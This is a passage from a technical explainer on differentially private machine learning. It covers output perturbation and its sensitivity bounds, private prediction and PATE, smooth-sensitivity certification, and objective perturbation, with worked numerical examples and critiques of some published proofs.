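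*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; journal version 2011) proved the standard bound on how far one record can move the final weights.

### How far one record moves the minimiser

Let J be the regularised average loss on a dataset, and J′ the same function after someone replaces the last record. Call their minimisers w and w′. The two objectives share the regularisation term and n − 1 records, so their difference g = J′ − J has only two terms:

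g(v) = (1/n) [ℓ(v; x′ₙ, y′ₙ) − ℓ(v; xₙ, yₙ)]

The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so ∇J(w) = 0 and ∇J(w′) + ∇g(w′) = 0. At the new minimum, the old objective therefore has gradient −∇g(w′), which comes entirely from the swapped record.

Strong convexity converts this gradient into a distance. For a λ-strongly convex function,

(∇J(w) − ∇J(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ λ‖w − w′‖²

Substituting the two gradients turns the left side into ∇g(w′) · (w − w′). A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so ‖∇g(w′)‖ · ‖w − w′‖ ≥ λ‖w − w′‖², and dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ leaves ‖w − w′‖ ≤ ‖∇g(w′)‖/λ. Each of the two loss gradients in g has norm at most 1, which makes ‖∇g(w′)‖ at most 2/n. Hence

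‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2/(nλ)

The proof requires feature vectors of norm at most 1, a convex and differentiable loss with slope at most 1, and a differentiable, strongly convex regulariser. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights meets these conditions. The hinge loss used in support vector machines is not differentiable at one point, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights does not qualify because it is not strongly convex.

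In the worked example, the sensitivity is 2/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02, and the classical Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.097 per coordinate. That is a hundredth of the noise each person would need to add to randomise their own features. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the noise in any record's score w·x has a standard deviation of at most 0.097. A shift of one standard deviation changes a predicted probability by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

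To achieve pure ε-differential privacy, Chaudhuri and colleagues draw a noise vector b with probability density proportional to exp(−nλε‖b‖/2). In the example, this vector has an average length of 1.0. The Gaussian vector is shorter, with a typical length of 0.69, but its privacy guarantee requires a small δ.

### Choosing the regularisation strength

The noise is inversely proportional to the regularisation strength λ, so a developer can reduce it by regularising more. But stronger regularisation pulls the weights towards zero and away from the best fit.

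Two bounds on the average logistic loss show the trade-off between noise and regularisation. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the loss by at most σ²/8 on average, because the second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds ¼. Regularisation raises it by at most (λ/2)‖v‖² compared with any other weights v. The table applies these bounds to the worked example, assuming that the best unregularised weights have length 3. For comparison, a model that gives every record a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

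| λ | Sensitivity | Noise per coordinate | Loss from noise, at most | Loss from regularisation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.0073 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.097 | 0.0012 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0097 | 0.00001 | 0.45 |

The sum of the two bounds is smallest near λ = 0.004. With 100,000 records, the best λ falls to about 0.0008, because each record has less influence on the trained weights in a larger dataset and less regularisation is needed.

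Developers normally choose λ by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out records. That choice also depends on private data, and the guarantee for a single noisy release does not cover it. Chaudhuri and colleagues train one classifier per candidate value on separate portions of the data, then choose one with a randomised selection rule. Using separate portions keeps the privacy losses from training from adding up, but the researchers acknowledge that the method needs significantly more data. With five candidates, each classifier in the example would be trained on at most 2,000 records, and the sensitivity at λ = 0.01 would rise from 0.02 to 0.1.

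### What the solver actually returns

The proof applies to the exact minimiser, where the gradient is zero. Real solvers stop near it, so on two neighbouring datasets their outputs may be further apart than the exact minimisers are.

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) adds the solver's error to the sensitivity. If the objective value at the returned weights is within α of the minimum, strong convexity implies that the weights are within √(2α/λ) of the minimiser. The runs on the two neighbouring datasets can each be off by this much, so the sensitivity grows by 2√(2α/λ). To keep this increase to at most a tenth of the original sensitivity of 0.02, the solver in the example has to get within 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the minimum objective value. A developer can check this without knowing the minimum. By the inequality used in the proof, the distance to the minimiser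 is at most ‖∇J‖/λ, so a gradient norm of 10⁻⁵ or less is enough.

A solver may also reach its target only with high probability. Feldman and colleagues then add the probability of failure to δ.

A second-order solver easily reaches this precision with 50 features, but SGD does not, and developers often stop it after a few passes on large datasets. Wu and colleagues therefore bound the sensitivity of SGD's output rather than that of the exact minimiser, and their bound holds even if SGD has not converged.

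The analysis compares two runs on neighbouring datasets that visit the records in the same random order, which is enough because the shuffle does not depend on the data. The runs stay identical until they reach the record that differs. At that step each run moves by at most ηL, where η is the learning rate and L bounds the length of the gradient, so the two sets of weights end up at most 2ηL apart.

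After the step where their records differ, both runs process the same records. For a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, a gradient step on the same record never moves two sets of weights further apart. Each pass over the data can therefore add at most 2ηL to the distance between them, and k passes with a constant learning rate have a sensitivity of at most 2kLη. With L = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten, so the extra passes that improve the fit also require more noise.

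With a strongly convex loss, later steps shrink the gap between the two runs. Suppose the learning rate at step t is 1/(λt). A differing record at step t separates the runs by at most 2L/(λt), and every later step s multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/s. By step T these factors multiply to t/T, leaving a gap of at most 2L/(λT), whatever the value of t. In k passes the record comes up k times in T = kn steps, so the total is at most 2L/(λn), regardless of the number of passes. In the worked example, L must include the gradient of the regulariser, which makes it 1.12 for weights of length at most 12. The sensitivity is then 0.0224, slightly above the 0.02 for the exact minimiser.

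Wu and colleagues also state that processing records in batches of b divides all these bounds by b. This is right for the constant learning rate. With the decreasing rate, batching does not lower the bound, because a pass has only n/b steps in which the gap can shrink. This agrees with the fact that SGD that converges has the minimiser's sensitivity, which does not depend on the batch size. A developer who divided the noise by b in this case would add too little.

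Wu and colleagues ran their experiments in Bismarck, a system for training models in a database. Output perturbation added almost no running time and reached up to four times the test accuracy of two private SGD algorithms from 2013 and 2014. They list mini-batches among the extensions they used, so insufficient noise may explain part of that advantage on strongly convex problems. The comparison also predates the wide use of tighter privacy accounting for noisy gradients.

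### Adding noise in phases

Without strong convexity, one pass of well-tuned SGD has a sensitivity of order R/√n, where R is the distance from the starting point to the best weights. Noise on that scale makes the final weights much less accurate. Feldman and colleagues noticed that it is acceptable in intermediate weights, which only have to be closer to the best weights than the starting point was. Their algorithm repeats output perturbation, starting each time from the improved weights.

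For n records, it runs about log₂ n phases. Phase i works as follows:

1. Take n/2ⁱ records that no other phase uses.
2. Run one pass of SGD from the previous phase's noisy weights, with a learning rate of η/4ⁱ, and average the iterates.
3. Add Gaussian noise proportional to this learning rate, and pass the result to the next phase.

With 10,000 records there are 14 phases. The first uses 5,000 records, and each later phase uses half as many as the one before. For the worked example's 50 features and privacy budget, the noise in the first phase is typically as long as the distance from the starting weights to the best weights, so that phase alone achieves little. But the noise becomes four times shorter with each phase, so by the fifth it is 256 times shorter than in the first.

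The last phases are the most precise even though they use the fewest records, because the bound on a phase's error shrinks from one phase to the next. The bound has two terms. The first is the squared starting distance divided by twice the product of the learning rate and the number of records. With each phase, the squared distance falls 16-fold and the divisor falls 8-fold, so this term halves. The second term is proportional to the learning rate and falls fourfold. The errors of all the phases therefore add up to a small multiple of the error in the first.

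Privacy losses do not accumulate across phases, because each record is used in only one. Later phases depend on that record only through weights that already contain noise, which is post-processing, so the holder could publish the noisy weights of every phase without further privacy loss.

The whole procedure computes n gradients, the same as one ordinary pass, and its excess risk on new data from the same population matches the best possible in order of magnitude. It needs a mildly smooth loss. For losses with corners, Feldman and colleagues replace SGD in each phase with regularised ERM that penalises distance from the previous phase's weights, which takes on the order of n² gradients. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, keeps the phases but replaces output perturbation with an optimiser that is itself private in each phase.

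### Product noise

The length of a Gaussian noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, propose a shorter alternative called "product noise". They pick a uniformly random direction and multiply it by a scale σ_M and the absolute value of a single standard normal draw. They calculate that, at δ = 10⁻⁵, this noise is shorter than classical Gaussian noise in 14 or more dimensions, and that in very high dimensions its average squared length is about 1/127 that of the Gaussian noise.

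They tested it as output perturbation for logistic regression and a smoothed support vector machine on six datasets: Adult, KDDCup99, MNIST, Synthetic-H, Real-sim and RCV1. Logistic regression on RCV1 reached 95.64% test accuracy at a nominal ε of 0.1. At a nominal ε of about 0.003 it reached 74.46%, while classical Gaussian noise reached 65.43% and exactly calibrated Gaussian noise reached 70.80%, both at an ε ten times as large.

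The method that reaches these accuracies does not provide the stated privacy, because the proof contains an error. The proof compares the likelihood of the noise's length when it should compare the likelihood of each output. The probability of a given length r is spread over a sphere whose surface area grows as r^(M−1) in M dimensions, and the proof omits this factor. Product noise is therefore far more concentrated around the true weights than the proof accounts for.

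A calculation with their formula confirms the problem. For 10,000 weights and ε = 0.1, σ_M is about 430 times the sensitivity. With probability of about 0.0009, the random length of the noise is less than half the sensitivity, so the released weights fall within that distance of the true ones. If a neighbouring dataset's true weights are one sensitivity away, its noise would have to point within 30 degrees of one particular direction to release weights in the same region, which practically never happens in 10,000 dimensions. Differential privacy therefore requires a δ of at least 0.0009, but the experiments set δ = 1/n², which is 10⁻⁸ for 10,000 records.

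The RCV1 result at ε = 0.1 is also odd because it beats the 93.79% accuracy of the model without noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as regularisation and counteracts overfitting. But adding mean-zero noise to the weights of a linear model can only raise its average logistic loss, on test data as well as training data. Accuracy can still rise by chance or because the decision boundary shifts, so the result is possible, but it is not evidence of a better mechanism.

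### Why the argument fails for neural networks

Every bound above relies on convexity. Without it, a gradient step can push two sets of weights apart, even when both runs process the same record. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two points, one step can multiply the gap between the weights by up to 1 + ηβ. With ηβ = 0.01, 10,000 steps allow a factor of about 10⁴³. Real training runs rarely diverge that much, but the noise has to be scaled to a proven upper bound on the gap.

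Even the exact minimiser of a non-convex loss can move far when one record is replaced. For example, a model might have a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)² − s·w, where each record contributes s = +1 or s = −1. The average loss has two local minima, near w = −1 and w = +1, and the majority of the records determines which is lower. With 5,001 positive and 5,000 negative records, the minimiser is near +1. Replacing one positive record with a negative one moves it to near −1. This distance of about 2 does not shrink as the dataset grows, so more data does not reduce the noise that output perturbation needs.

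Kang, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Differentially Private ERM Based on Data Perturbation* that removing a record shifts the minimiser by about H⁻¹∇ℓ/n, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and ∇ℓ is the record's gradient. If the average loss is λ-strongly convex, its curvature is at least λ in every direction, so the estimated shift is at most 1/(nλ) when ∇ℓ has norm at most 1. Kang and colleagues assume positive curvature, which the formula requires. Neural network losses typically have many nearly flat directions, in which the estimated shift becomes very large, and their curvature can be negative away from a minimum.

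The data holder could bound the sensitivity by shrinking any trained weight vector longer than some limit R to length R. Two such vectors are at most 2R apart, which is then the largest possible sensitivity. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise would have a standard deviation of 9.7R per coordinate. With a million weights, the noise vector would be about 9,700 times as long as the longest permitted weight vector.

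Output perturbation can still protect part of a network. If the holder freezes a network trained on public data and uses it only to compute features, fitting a regularised logistic regression on those features is a strongly convex problem. The 2/(nλ) bound then applies to the new layer, provided the features are scaled to norm at most 1. The frozen weights need no noise because they don't depend on the private records.

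## Output perturbation of the model's predictions

A company that runs a neural network on its own servers can answer customers' questions without publishing the weights, so it doesn't need to bound how much one training record can change them. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formalised this arrangement as private prediction. The developer trains without noise, keeps the weights secret and randomises each answer. The transcript of questions and answers must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to the training data for every strategy of asking questions, including those that choose each question based on earlier answers.

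Keeping a model secret does not by itself protect its training data. Dwork and Feldman cite membership inference attacks that succeeded using only the predictions returned by Amazon's and Google's commercial interfaces.

### The noise on one answer

In the worked example, one record changes the weights by at most 0.02, so it changes any score w·x by at most 0.02 as well. Laplace noise of scale 0.02 makes one score private at ε = 1. Its standard deviation is 0.028, compared with up to 0.097 when the noise is added to the weights. Under simple composition, four answers at the same total ε need a standard deviation of 0.11 each, while noisy weights can be used to answer any number of questions at up to 0.097. For strongly convex models, perturbing the predictions therefore adds less noise only when there are a few questions to answer.

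Neural networks have no useful bound on how far their weights can move when one training record changes, but a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0 cannot change by more than 1. The developer can add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the answer and report "yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. At ε = 1, this reports the network's real answer 69.7% of the time. If the same budget is split evenly across 100 answers, that falls to 50.2%, barely better than chance.

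### Votes from many models

A better method reduces the influence of each record before adding noise. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011; conference version 2007) introduced this method, called sample-and-aggregate. The data holder splits the records into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each part and releases a noisy summary of the models' predictions. Replacing one record affects only one model, so in a vote among 250 models it changes at most one vote, however unstable the training is.

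The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Dwork and Feldman bound the number of examples needed in terms of the VC dimension d, which describes how rich a class of classification rules is. If some rule in the class is always right, private prediction with error α needs on the order of d/(εα) examples, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Training a model under pure differential privacy can need far more. For linear classifiers on p features with N possible values each, the number of examples grows with p² log N, compared with p for private prediction. If no rule is always right, the models disagree more often, and the bound for aggregation rises to d/(εα³).

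Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, built a training method on this idea and named it PATE, for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It works as follows:

1. Split the private records into separate parts and train a "teacher" model on each, by any method.
2. Give all the teachers the same unlabelled public input and count their votes for each label.
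3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to every count and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public inputs, then train a "student" model on the inputs and their noisy labels.

Replacing one record can change one teacher's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each label therefore uses 2γ of the pure differential privacy budget.

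The fourth step turns private prediction into a model that the developer can release. The student trains only on public inputs and differentially private labels, so its weights have the same privacy guarantee as the labels, by post-processing. The teachers would have to stop answering once the privacy budget ran out, but the student can answer indefinitely, and its guarantee holds even if attackers inspect its weights. The method requires unlabelled public data that resemble the private data.

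### A vote among 250 teachers

If 250 teachers label 100 inputs with a total budget of ε = 1, simple composition leaves ε = 0.01 for each label. Then γ is 0.005 and the Laplace noise has scale 200, nearly as large as the total number of votes.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song et al., 2018) switched to Gaussian noise. Changing one vote moves the list of counts a Euclidean distance of √2, so each label uses ρ = 1/σ² of the privacy budget under zCDP. Dividing the budget of ρ ≈ 0.0208 among 100 labels gives a standard deviation of about 69. Much of the improvement comes from the accounting, because Laplace noise analysed under zCDP needs a scale of only 98. The table shows how often each kind of noise releases the losing label when there are two labels.

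| Votes | Laplace, scale 200 | Laplace, scale 98 | Gaussian, standard deviation 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 0 | 23% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 200 to 50 | 32% | 19% | 6% |
| 150 to 100 | 44% | 38% | 31% |
| 130 to 120 | 49% | 47% | 46% |

The most popular label reliably wins only if the gap between the two highest vote counts is large compared with the noise. More teachers widen the gap as long as each has enough data to learn from. In the worked example, 250 teachers would have 40 records each to fit 50 weights, so many would be poor classifiers and their votes would often split. PATE suits larger datasets. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 250 teachers had 240 images each and an average accuracy of 83.9%, and the gap between the two most popular labels averaged more than 60% of the votes.

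Papernot, Song and colleagues found that Gaussian noise led to less privacy loss than Laplace noise at the same accuracy. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a family of noise distributions that includes both and found nearly equal trade-offs between privacy and accuracy, so the shape of the noise seems to matter less than the early results suggested.

### Lower privacy costs when teachers agree

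The calculation above assigns the same privacy loss to every label. But when the vote is lopsided, switching one vote barely changes the probability of any outcome, so the actual loss is much smaller. The first PATE experiment on MNIST obtained 100 labels with Laplace noise of scale 20, which gives ε = 10 under simple composition and 5.80 under a tighter general theorem. Taking the actual votes into account lowered ε to 2.04, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The student classified 98.0% of test images correctly, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy.

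An ε computed from the votes depends on private data, so publishing it can leak information. The ε published for the 2016 experiments nevertheless had no noise added. Papernot, Song and colleagues later showed how to publish a noisy version that is less than 50% larger than the original.

"Scalable Private Learning with PATE" also lets the teachers decline to answer. An input gets a label only if its top vote count, plus noise, reaches a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. The student loses little from the missing labels because teachers who disagree are more likely to be wrong. In the largest test, 5,000 teachers trained on 65 million images of 150 typographic symbols. The student reached 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.84 and δ = 10⁻⁸, against 82.2% without privacy. General composition theorems would have given ε = 10.14 for the same run.

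For output perturbation, Xu and colleagues cite work by Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta that also protects answers rather than weights. For each query, the algorithm in the preprint, *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018), measures how many votes would have to change for another label to win, and adds noise to that number. If the result clears a threshold, the algorithm releases the winning label. Only queries that fail this check use up the main privacy budget, so the amount of private data needed grows with the square root of the number of unstable queries, not of all queries. If too many queries are unstable, the accuracy guarantee no longer holds, but the privacy guarantee does. Bassily and colleagues also train a publishable classifier on the labels and, unlike the PATE papers, prove bounds on its error.

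### Noise that depends on the actual data

The noise added to teachers' votes is scaled as if one record could completely change a teacher, and the noise added to a single network's answers is scaled as if one record could completely change that network. Most answers are more stable than this. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) found that private training was often more accurate than private prediction, and this worst-case noise is a likely reason.

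The developer cannot simply scale the noise to the sensitivity of the actual dataset, called the local sensitivity. If one dataset has a local sensitivity of 0 and its neighbour has 1, the presence of noise would tell them apart. Nissim and colleagues solved this with smooth sensitivity, which is the largest value obtained by multiplying each possible dataset's local sensitivity by e^(−βk), where k is the number of record changes between that dataset and the actual one. Smooth sensitivity changes by at most a factor of e^β between neighbours, so the amount of noise reveals little.

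If a yes-or-no answer is certain to stay the same after any k record changes, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk). With Laplace noise of scale 2e^(−βk)/ε, the guarantee requires β ≤ ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), or 0.041 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This noise is smaller than the ordinary Laplace noise of scale 1 only when k is at least 17. At k = 50, it reverses the answer about 7% of the time, compared with 30% for the ordinary noise. At k = 100, it almost never does.

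Trying out every possible set of 50 changed records is impossible. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead compute a range for each weight that is certain to contain every value training could have reached. The ranges start at the initial weights, and each training step widens them:

1. For each record in the batch, compute the lowest and highest value of every gradient coordinate over all weights within the current ranges, and clip these values to between −γ and γ.
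2. Assume that k records in the batch could be replaced by others whose gradients push as far as clipping allows, and find the lowest and highest possible average gradient.
3. Update both ends of each weight's range accordingly.

After training, the developer runs a query through the network with a range in place of each weight. If the answer is the same across all the resulting predictions, no k changes to the training data can alter it.

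The ranges are often much wider than necessary because simple interval arithmetic ignores how the weights depend on each other. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on a classifier with 10 weights and 128 training points, allowing one flipped label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact optimisation over the whole training run reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

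Larger models have to use the fast version. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin et al., 2024) applied it to the last layers of an image classifier, which were fine-tuned on 7,754 retinal scans showing a new disease. The method kept accuracy high at ε values up to ten times smaller than those needed with noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1. It also worked for a 100-unit network that classified film reviews from the embeddings of the language model GPT-2 with about 80% accuracy. Computing the ranges took two to four times as long as ordinary training, and tight results need several runs with different values of k.

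The tenfold figure may be too high. Wicker and colleagues print the discount as e^(−2βk), with an exponent twice as large as the definition of smooth sensitivity allows. If their experiments used the printed formula, the true ε is up to twice the stated one, and the improvement could be as low as fivefold.

### Certified bounds compared with PATE and DP-SGD

In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method from labels to numerical predictions, including predictions with no known upper limit. They tested it on California house prices, using 20,640 records and a small neural network. At ε = 1, the method's error was 4.5 times lower than with ordinary sensitivity-based noise under pure differential privacy, and over 30 times lower with δ = 10⁻⁵.

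The paper's introduction claims an improvement of several orders of magnitude over PATE, but on the housing data the certified method used alone on all the records was less accurate than a PATE variant that averages the teachers' predictions. Under pure differential privacy, that variant was the most accurate method tested. With δ = 10⁻⁵, combining the two methods, with certified bounds for each teacher, gave the best results.

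Ghitu and Wicker also add noise to the weights, treating them as one long numerical prediction. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, uses the computed ranges to set the noise, so it does not need a convex loss. It can add noise once after training or at several points during training. Each time, the noisy weights become the new starting point and the ranges reset to zero width.

The certified method was compared with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients at every step, on images of five handwritten digits and on film reviews. The certified models had at most 45 weights. When DP-SGD used the same training settings and pure differential privacy, the certified method was more accurate on the digits at ε = 5 and above. DP-SGD with settings tuned on public data was more accurate than the certified method in every setup and matched non-private accuracy at ε = 1. Under pure differential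 privacy, the certified method needed ε = 15 on the digits and ε = 5 on the reviews to match non-private accuracy.

The method does not scale to large networks. The sensitivity includes the sum of the uncertainty in all the weights, and the largest allowed β is inversely proportional to the number of weights. With 50 weights and pure differential privacy at ε = 1, β is at most 1/300, so the sensitivity of a dataset 100 changes away is still weighted at 72%. The ranges also widen as they pass through non-linear layers. Ghitu and Wicker therefore recommend the method for compact models or for the small trainable part of a large pre-trained one.

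### Releasing only a noisy model's outputs

A developer can also add noise to the weights, keep them secret, and publish only synthetic data that the model generates. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the synthetic data leaks no more than the noisy weights would. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet et al., 2025) examines whether it leaks less, using linear regression with Gaussian noise on the weights.

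If an attacker chooses the input, one output can leak as much as releasing all the weights. Let μ be the difference between the weights trained on two neighbouring datasets. An input z of length 1 shifts the output by μz, and the noise in the output has the same standard deviation σ as the noise on each weight. In the worst case, z points in the same direction as μ, and the output shifts by the full length of μ. Pierquin and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent with noise at every step, run until it converges.

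Keeping the model's inputs random and secret can strengthen the privacy guarantee. With 50 features, the projection of the difference between two weight vectors onto a random direction is typically only about a seventh as long as the difference itself. Pierquin and colleagues prove that releasing far fewer synthetic points than the model has input features gives a stronger privacy guarantee than releasing the weights. Their proof covers only linear regression, and they describe its practical impact as limited.

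## Inner perturbation of the training objective

Objective perturbation adds noise to the loss before training, and minimising the noisy loss then shifts the weights less in directions where a small move raises the loss sharply. By contrast, adding noise to the trained weights shifts them equally far in every direction on average. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni proposed objective perturbation for logistic regression in 2008. They and Anand Sarwate extended it to empirical risk minimisation in 2011 and corrected an error in the original argument.

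### A random slope in the loss

The data holder draws one random vector b and minimises

J(w) + (b·w)/n

where J is the regularised average loss. The new term tilts the loss surface by a random slope. The probability density of b is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), so b points in a uniformly random direction and has an average length of 2d/ε′ for d weights. The budget ε′ is slightly smaller than ε:

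ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ))

Here c is the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the score w·x, which is ¼ for the logistic loss.

The guarantee of Chaudhuri and colleagues needs the same conditions as their bound for output perturbation, and also needs the loss and the regulariser to be twice differentiable and c to be finite. If λ is so small that ε′ would be zero or negative, the algorithm raises the regularisation to c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) and sets ε′ to ε/2. In the worked example, this happens only when λ is below about 0.00004.

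### From the noise to the minimiser

The proof compares how likely the same weights w are under two neighbouring datasets. The gradient of the tilted loss is zero at its minimum, so for each dataset exactly one noise vector, b = −n∇J(w), produces a given w. By the change-of-variables rule, the density of w is the density of that noise vector multiplied by a determinant, which measures how much the map from w to b scales volume.

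Replacing a record affects both factors. The two noise vectors differ only by the gradients of the old and new records, each of norm at most 1, so their lengths differ by at most 2 and their densities by a factor of at most e^ε′. The determinant comes from the matrix of second derivatives of nJ, whose eigenvalues are at least nλ. Replacing a record subtracts one matrix of size at most c and adds another, each acting in a single direction. This changes the determinant by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))², which equals e^(ε − ε′), so the product of the two factors changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

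In the worked example, nλ is 100 and c/(nλ) is 0.0025. The determinant factor is 1.005, and ε′ is about 0.995.

### Why it can beat output noise

With 50 weights, b has an average length of 100.5, so the slope b/n has an average length of about 0.01. By the strong convexity argument used for output perturbation, this slope moves the minimiser by at most 0.01/λ, or about 1.0. Pure-ε output noise in the same problem also has an average length of 1.0, so in the worst case objective perturbation has no advantage over output perturbation.

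The worst case applies only if the regulariser supplies all the curvature. The records also add curvature, so in a direction with total curvature h the minimiser moves by the slope divided by h, not λ. Each record adds at most ¼ in total across the 50 directions. If the records spread this curvature evenly, h is 0.015 and the average shift falls to 0.67.

Objective perturbation raises the loss less than output perturbation does. Adding a slope z to the objective raises the loss by about z²/(2h), where h is the curvature, whereas output noise of length z/λ raises it by hz²/(2λ²), (h/λ)² times as much. With evenly spread curvature, the average increase is 0.0034 for objective perturbation and 0.0077 for output perturbation. At λ = 0.001, the figures are about 0.009 and 0.31. Objective perturbation therefore lets a developer regularise less, which reduces the bias towards zero. The advantage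 shrinks when the model already predicts most records with high confidence, because the logistic loss is nearly flat there.

The general bounds by Chaudhuri and colleagues show the same pattern. They give a number of records that is enough to come within α of the loss of a reference classifier with weights of length r. Ignoring logarithms, the dominant privacy term in that number grows as dr²/(α^1.5 ε) for output perturbation and as dr/(αε) for objective perturbation.

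### Gaussian noise and a gap in the proofs

In 2012, Daniel Kifer, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta analysed objective perturbation with Gaussian noise, which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. Under the add-or-remove convention, their formula gives each coordinate of b a standard deviation of L√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε, where L is an upper bound on the norm of a record's gradient. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 10.1L.

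Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, showed that noise of about 3.9L is enough. In this range, their bound on δ is twice that of the Gaussian mechanism with the same noise, after a small deduction from ε for the determinant. This leaves little room for improvement, because the Gaussian mechanism is a special case of objective perturbation and needs 3.73L. The proof gives the correct deduction, but the theorem as printed subtracts a negative logarithm, which raises ε instead of lowering it and leads to too little noise.

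Redberg and colleagues also found a gap in earlier analyses. The usual proof requires the loss to depend on the weights only through the score w·x, as in logistic regression. The gradient of a replaced record then lies along its feature vector, so only the component of the noise vector b in that direction matters. With other losses, the gradient's direction can depend on the released weights and hence on b. The gradient may then line up with b, and the privacy bound gets worse as the number of weights grows.

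### When the solver stops early

The formula b = −n∇J(w) holds only at the exact minimum. A solver that stops earlier leaves a small gradient that depends on the data, so the privacy proof no longer applies to the weights it returns.

In 2019, Roger Iyengar and colleagues proposed a fix, approximate minima perturbation. The solver runs until the gradient norm of the tilted loss falls below a threshold τ, and the data holder then adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights. Redberg and colleagues treat this as two releases, the exact minimiser and the solver's error. By strong convexity, the error is at most τ/λ, so its sensitivity is at most 2τ/λ. With τ = 10⁻⁷ in the worked example, the sensitivity is 0.00002. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the error, the noise needs to be only about 0.001 per coordinate.

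Because the guarantee depends only on the final gradient norm, the developer can try different solvers and learning rates on the same tilted loss without further privacy loss. Changing λ or the noise level still affects the guarantee. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) uses the same two-part construction, with on the order of n log n gradient evaluations.

The extra noise is no longer necessary for some problems. In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) start gradient descent at zero, add one fixed random vector z to every gradient and release the last iterate. They prove that after enough steps, different values of z in the relevant region still lead to different iterates, so the change of variables works without an exact minimum. The error from stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

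The result covers regularised losses of w·x whose second derivative is bounded and varies smoothly, including the loss in the worked example. If the gradient's sensitivity is 0.0002 and z has a standard deviation four times that, the condition requires about 1,080 steps at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each using all 10,000 records. In the paper's own example, with a million records and 10,000 features, a sharper version of the condition reduced the requirement from 1,319 steps to 519.

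The starting point must not depend on the noise. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which gradient descent starts at a multiple of z and the two sources of noise cancel exactly, so the released weights have no randomness and therefore no privacy.

### Losses with unbounded gradients

Standard objective perturbation requires a limit on the size of every record's gradient. The squared loss has no such limit, because its gradient grows with the prediction error. Redberg and colleagues clip each gradient to a maximum length. If the loss depends on the weights w only through w·x, where x is the record's feature vector, the clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss. The privacy proof therefore still holds, although the new loss has a different minimum.

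*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (Cortild and Cartis, 2026) also makes the curvature random by adding a quadratic term (σ²/2)(w − w₀)ᵀW(w − w₀), where W is a random matrix and w₀ is a public reference point. A linear term hides differences between the records' gradients at w₀, and those differences need to be bounded only there. Replacing a record changes the curvature of the loss in only a few directions. A slightly different W would have produced the same minimiser, so the randomness of W hides the change.

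The method still needs a limit on each record's curvature, and the proof covers ε below 1. In regression experiments, the risk of linear perturbation rose with the diameter of the region of allowed weights, while the risk of the quadratic version stayed stable. However, W pulls the weights towards w₀, so the error bound grows with the squared distance between w₀ and the best weights.

### Noise on the coefficients of the loss

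Objective perturbation leaves the exact data inside the tilted loss, so the holder cannot publish that loss. The functional mechanism, which Jun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2012, removes this restriction by writing the loss as a polynomial in the weights and adding noise to its coefficients. For the logistic loss, a second-order Taylor expansion around zero gives

ln(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8, with m = y w·x

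Summed over all records, this polynomial depends on the data only through 50 linear and 1,275 quadratic coefficients. The data holder adds Laplace noise to each coefficient once. By post-processing, anyone can then minimise the noisy polynomial with any solver, for any number of steps, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

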